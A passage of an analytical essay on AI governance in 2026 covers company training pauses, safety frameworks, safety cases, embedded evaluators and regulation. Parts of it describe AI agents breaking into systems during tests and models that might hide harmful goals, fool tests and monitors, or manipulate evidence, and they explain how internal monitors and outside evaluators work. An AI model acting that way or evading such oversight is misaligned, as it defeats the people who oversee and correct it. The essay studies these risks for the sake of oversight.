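Expert warnings had a less direct influence. Similar warnings had been public since 2023 and none of these companies had paused, so arguments alone weren't enough. But the warnings may have shaped how people understood the incident. An engineer who had never heard that AI agents might pursue goals of their own could have treated the break-in as an ordinary security fault and patched it. Amodei also took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' statement. Some of the people who gave warnings, such as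 Pachocki, had a say in what their companies did next.

Public pressure better explains the September statements. Altman spoke to his staff the week Coxon's post was spreading, although his talks with the White House show that he had been moving in this direction since July. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. The shortage came after Astra's launch, so it can't explain the August pause, but it may have made slowing down more convenient in September.

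Expected regulation is a more plausible motive for Amodei's second essay than for the training pauses. Actualno notes in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and a company that wants to influence a law has good reason to publish its proposals just before lawmakers start writing it. But Amodei had been calling for regulation since 2023, so the election probably influenced the essay's timing more than his opinion.

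Anthropic's stock market listing is the hardest influence to judge. The company raised about $81 billion and began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei published the essay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* acknowledges that funds tracking MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

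Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, among the risks in its prospectus, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It probably would not have presented the delay to investors as a risk if the main purpose had been to sell shares. The stock market listing may have affected how Anthropic presented the delay, but faster progress and the summer's incidents better explain the decision to delay.

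This is partly encouraging, because two companies changed their plans when they saw evidence of danger. But they needed a failure to convince them, and they were lucky that it did little damage.

### Too small, or needless?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Only the company saw the original November date, and it alone will decide when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and the 14-day rule depends on that distinction. Evaluators with enough access could check both the delay and how Anthropic classifies its research.

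Six weeks is also a short delay given how much Anthropic has sped up. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continued for a year, except for six weeks with no progress at all, Anthropic would achieve as much as in 92 weeks at the old pace (46 × 2) instead of 104, which is still 77% more than the year before. Amodei answers that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can set a company back against its competitors and still do little to slow the field.

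Other critics complain that the promises depend too much on rivals. Tech Trenches recalls that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every competitor did the same. The six-week delay is an improvement because it has no such condition, but Altman's plans for limits still depend on other companies agreeing to them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that self-regulation isn't enough, but doubts that mandatory risk reports would have much effect on a company determined to game them.

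Other critics think there is already too much caution. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He argues that officials with the power to switch off AI development would themselves be a danger, and that the plan invites regulatory capture. Amodei asks that regulators follow clear procedures, but this only partly answers the worry about officials' power, since they can abuse clear procedures too. His proposals would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not a new company trying to reach the frontier.

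The US government has mostly sided with the companies that want to continue. A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Trump called the September accord "morally binding" but resisted new safety rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times). The accord does commit Meta and xAI to outside audits, which is more than most of their earlier statements did.

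According to Alberto, the Chinese side rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Trump did. Amodei notes that the two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI. Amodei puts America's lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a six-week delay by every American company would use up between 12% and 23% of it.

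### Does admitting the danger create liability?

On 12 November 2026, several nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reported that they quote warnings from the companies' own leaders.

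In court, an executive's estimate of the risk shows that the company knew about the danger, though it is no better evidence of the danger itself than it is anywhere else. In a negligence case, carrying on despite a known risk is usually worse than having had no reason to suspect it. If lawyers persuade executives to say less for this reason, the public will lose some of its best information about what developers believe.

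Silence has legal risks too, because courts can order companies to hand over internal messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit if its leaders speak openly. If they stay quiet, the chance is 5% as long as their private fears remain hidden, but 30% if those fears come out and the company appears to have concealed them. In that case, silence lowers the legal risk only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. After more than two dozen people spoke to Axios about fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI, neither company can count on a chance that low. A listed company also has to disclose serious risks to its investors, so Anthropic couldn't simply stop mentioning them.

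The lawsuit hadn't silenced the leaders by the end of November. Amodei, Altman and Brockman all published new warnings 18 days after the nonprofits filed it. That is too soon to rule out a slower effect, particularly on less famous executives, who may be easier for their lawyers to persuade to stay quiet.

Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Under that standard, a company whose leader acknowledges a danger is in a weak position if the leader does nothing about it, but has a defence if it can point to tests, delays and outside checks.

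Lawmakers could encourage candour further by stopping plaintiffs from using a published risk estimate as proof of fault. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. They generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. The new rule should protect only the estimate, so that a company that published a high figure and then ignored it would still have to answer for ignoring it.

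## Letting others judge: thresholds, safety cases and outside evaluators

A developer that decides for itself whether its next model is safe has a stake in the answer, and it has to decide when the pressure to continue is greatest. By then it has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be weeks from releasing something similar. NASA's managers faced that kind of pressure the night before *Challenger*'s launch. A company can prepare by setting its rules well before the decision. It can also require itself to prove that a model is safe, or let outsiders examine the evidence.

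### What happens at a threshold

A safety framework consists mostly of a company's promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model becomes capable of something dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical model could open new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

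OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for hacking in August 2026. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. After several days of tests on its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

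OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that followed. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which can page the safety and security teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

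OpenAI deserves credit for acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for proof of danger. But its framework is much vaguer about when safeguards are good enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objects that the framework barely mentions how sure the company has to be, so it "isn't much of a commitment". One executive could take "sufficiently minimized" to mean 90% confidence and another 99.9%. Astra went from a possible Critical rating to a public launch in about a month, and outsiders had no fixed standard for judging that decision.

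Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, includes a warning that should trigger before a model reaches a "critical capability level". A model reaches one such level if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends exceptionally strong protection for the weights of such a model, but says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

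The exceptions matter most for existential risk. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, Google requires safeguards on the model's behaviour before releasing it or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not before developing it further. Google must still secure the weights, though it can accept weaker security if that matches how other companies protect similar models. When assessing misuse, it can also count a rival's equally capable but less protected model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. That is often true, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

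Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't say who that is. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes parts of the April 2026 update but criticises Google's continued reliance on internal judgement.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports.

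Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it published the new policy. Its staff had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to arrive before such trials finish. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced.

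GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Capabilities are hard to measure, but that doesn't justify dropping the promise, because a company can treat a doubtful case as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already been doing that. The argument about rivals is stronger, although Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023. The company says it had hoped governments would act by the time it reached the higher levels.

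The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic was revising its promises just as they were beginning to matter. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Still, dropping the promise openly was more honest than keeping it in name and defining the higher levels so loosely that Anthropic would never have to pause.

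The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits the company to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at twice the pace it would be 81-fold.

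Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached this threshold, by comparing the pace of improvement in its models' overall capabilities with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which sounds close to the threshold, but that estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses a different baseline. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold doesn't apply if AI merely prevents progress from slowing down.

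If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the reason companies usually give for continuing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and the six-week delay it announced in November makes this more believable, but considering a pause does not commit it to one.

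### Making the developer prove safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

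All three companies have moved in this direction. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of following a fixed list of controls. Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI introduced safety cases after the break-in at Hugging Face and reviews a model before its staff can use it for practical work and again before release. The company says that these requirements slow its releases and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

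Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, is examining claims of this kind at OpenAI. Its staff will assess whether

- training gave the models no incentive to undermine their developers,
- demanding tests fail to provoke such behaviour,
- the models have never attempted it during internal use, and
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Several claims make a stronger case than one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of having a harmful goal the tests missed, and that monitors miss 10% of harmful attempts by models. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5% chance that the model has such a goal and gets its first attempt past the monitors. But a model that can fool the tests is probably also good at fooling the monitors. If the monitors would miss 60% of its attempts, the chance is 3%,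 six times as high.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

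It is encouraging that Anthropic let METR see this material and publish such a critical conclusion. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the company's safety argument is good enough. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that readers can't judge the risk. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic might not send them the report until a week after its board receives it, so their objections could arrive after the company has decided.

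A safety case also has limits that a better reviewer can't remove. Early cases can rely on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it has harmful goals. As models improve, that argument stops working, and the developer has to show that the model has no such goals or that the safeguards would hold if it did. This is much harder if the model can recognise a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, those systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. Ord and colleagues' work on safety reports also implies that no safety case can support a claim that the risk of extinction is one in a million, because the argument is too likely to contain a mistake.

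A convincing safety case for one model also does nothing to reduce the danger from other models. Anthropic's policy allows it to justify a model partly by arguing that rival systems are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. This is a sensible precaution, but the argument can't show that the model is safe, only that it adds little to the danger.

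At best, then, a developer can show that a particular model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe when people use it in a particular way. That is still useful, because a company that accepts the burden of proof will have to wait whenever it can't make a convincing case for its next model, even if nobody can prove that the model is dangerous.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei and Altman promised employee-level access to embedded evaluators, so called because they work inside the company. Amodei wanted them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

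Outside testers had worked under tighter restrictions until then. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. Some earlier work was more open. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it noted.

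The September promises left open who would control publication. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. This conflict is hard to avoid, since the details a company most wants to keep secret can also be important for judging the risk. METR proposed that evaluators should be able to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and tell readers what they couldn't see or had to leave out.

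A day later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that met many of these concerns. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged information or its models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what it had to remove.

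Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Only METR has the highest level, which combines similar publication rights with access close to an employee's.

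For METR, this comes close to what Amodei promised. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two further parts of the August report, on misalignment and automated research. Most of what he promised for the other evaluators is still only planned.

Accenture is a more awkward choice. Anthropic named the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

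Anthropic seems to agree, since its own policy bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from formally reviewing its risk reports. That rule doesn't cover every embedded evaluator, but the same reasoning applies to them all. Accenture may well have useful technical skills, and Anthropic could employ it to improve safety without presenting it as an independent judge.

### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

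"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag. He added that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

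Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they may not need to. Suppose a company conceals 20 serious incidents and evaluators examine a random 5% of all its records. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That risk might deter a company from concealing incidents regularly. It would do much less to deter a company from hiding a single failure, which evaluators would find only 5% of the time. The calculation holds only if the evaluators choose which records to examine and recognise an incident when they see one.

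METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A team that small can find faults, but it could not show that none remain.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length and considers all four good choices.

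- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
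- Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI to monitor and correct its training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

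These projects are worthwhile, and some give the assessors training data and unreleased models, but they don't provide the access Altman promised. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal.

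OpenAI replies that it has to balance access with security and confidentiality, that the industry has no standard terms yet, and that the agreements are a first phase. The three safety researchers it fired around the start of October think it has retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having such conversations at all. The three aren't neutral, because they are in dispute with OpenAI, but anyone can compare the published terms with the promise.

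### Who can stop a model?

| Mechanism | Who chooses the judge | What the judge sees | What the judge may publish | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and internal safety cases | The company | Whatever its staff collect | Whatever the company allows | Yes |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The report with very few redactions | Anything except confidential information | No |
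| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly everything its risk teams see | Findings, with narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Material agreed for each project | Varies; some results stay private | No |

Only people in the company or its governing bodies have the power to stop a model, but that power can have an effect. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation's board can delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had caused others. The group adds that nobody has explained when or why the committee used these powers.

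Outside evaluators can influence a decision indirectly, because a damning report could alarm investors, staff and lawmakers, but only if it appears in time. A company could give evaluators more influence without a permanent veto. For example, it could promise that a serious objection would automatically delay a model for 30 days, and that its board would answer the objection in public before the model went ahead. This would limit the harm a mistaken evaluator could do and make it harder for the company to ignore a good one.

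It would also help if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators. An organisation that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism, though METR has criticised companies that gave it access. Anthropic took a small step towards independent selection in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

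### The White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to a similar mix of checks by their own staff, an outside auditor and a board committee. Under the accord, they should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

Trump's AI accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

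Supporting independent audits was still a notable change for the Trump administration. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

In December the six companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each has to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for the board committee to meet by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors' conclusions. Each company will write its own standards, and its auditor will start before they have to be in place.

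### What the law requires

State laws require less than the accord in some ways, but companies can't opt out of them. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports that the New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, so embarrassment may deter companies more than the fine does.

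Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The companies will still hire their own auditors.

Good audits will depend on confidential information from both the company and the auditor. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing and supported the Illinois bill, argues that auditors need deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knew them could prepare its model for them. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts.

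A compliance audit can show that a company follows its rules, but not that the rules are strict enough. If auditors mainly check a company against its own framework, a company that makes vague promises will pass more easily than one that makes demanding ones. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting minimum standards for the frameworks.

The European Commission has enforcement powers that all these auditors lack. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that it can now evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover. AI companies don't choose the Commission as their evaluator and can't end its mandate. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models outside its authority. That would matter because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations'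 systems during tests.
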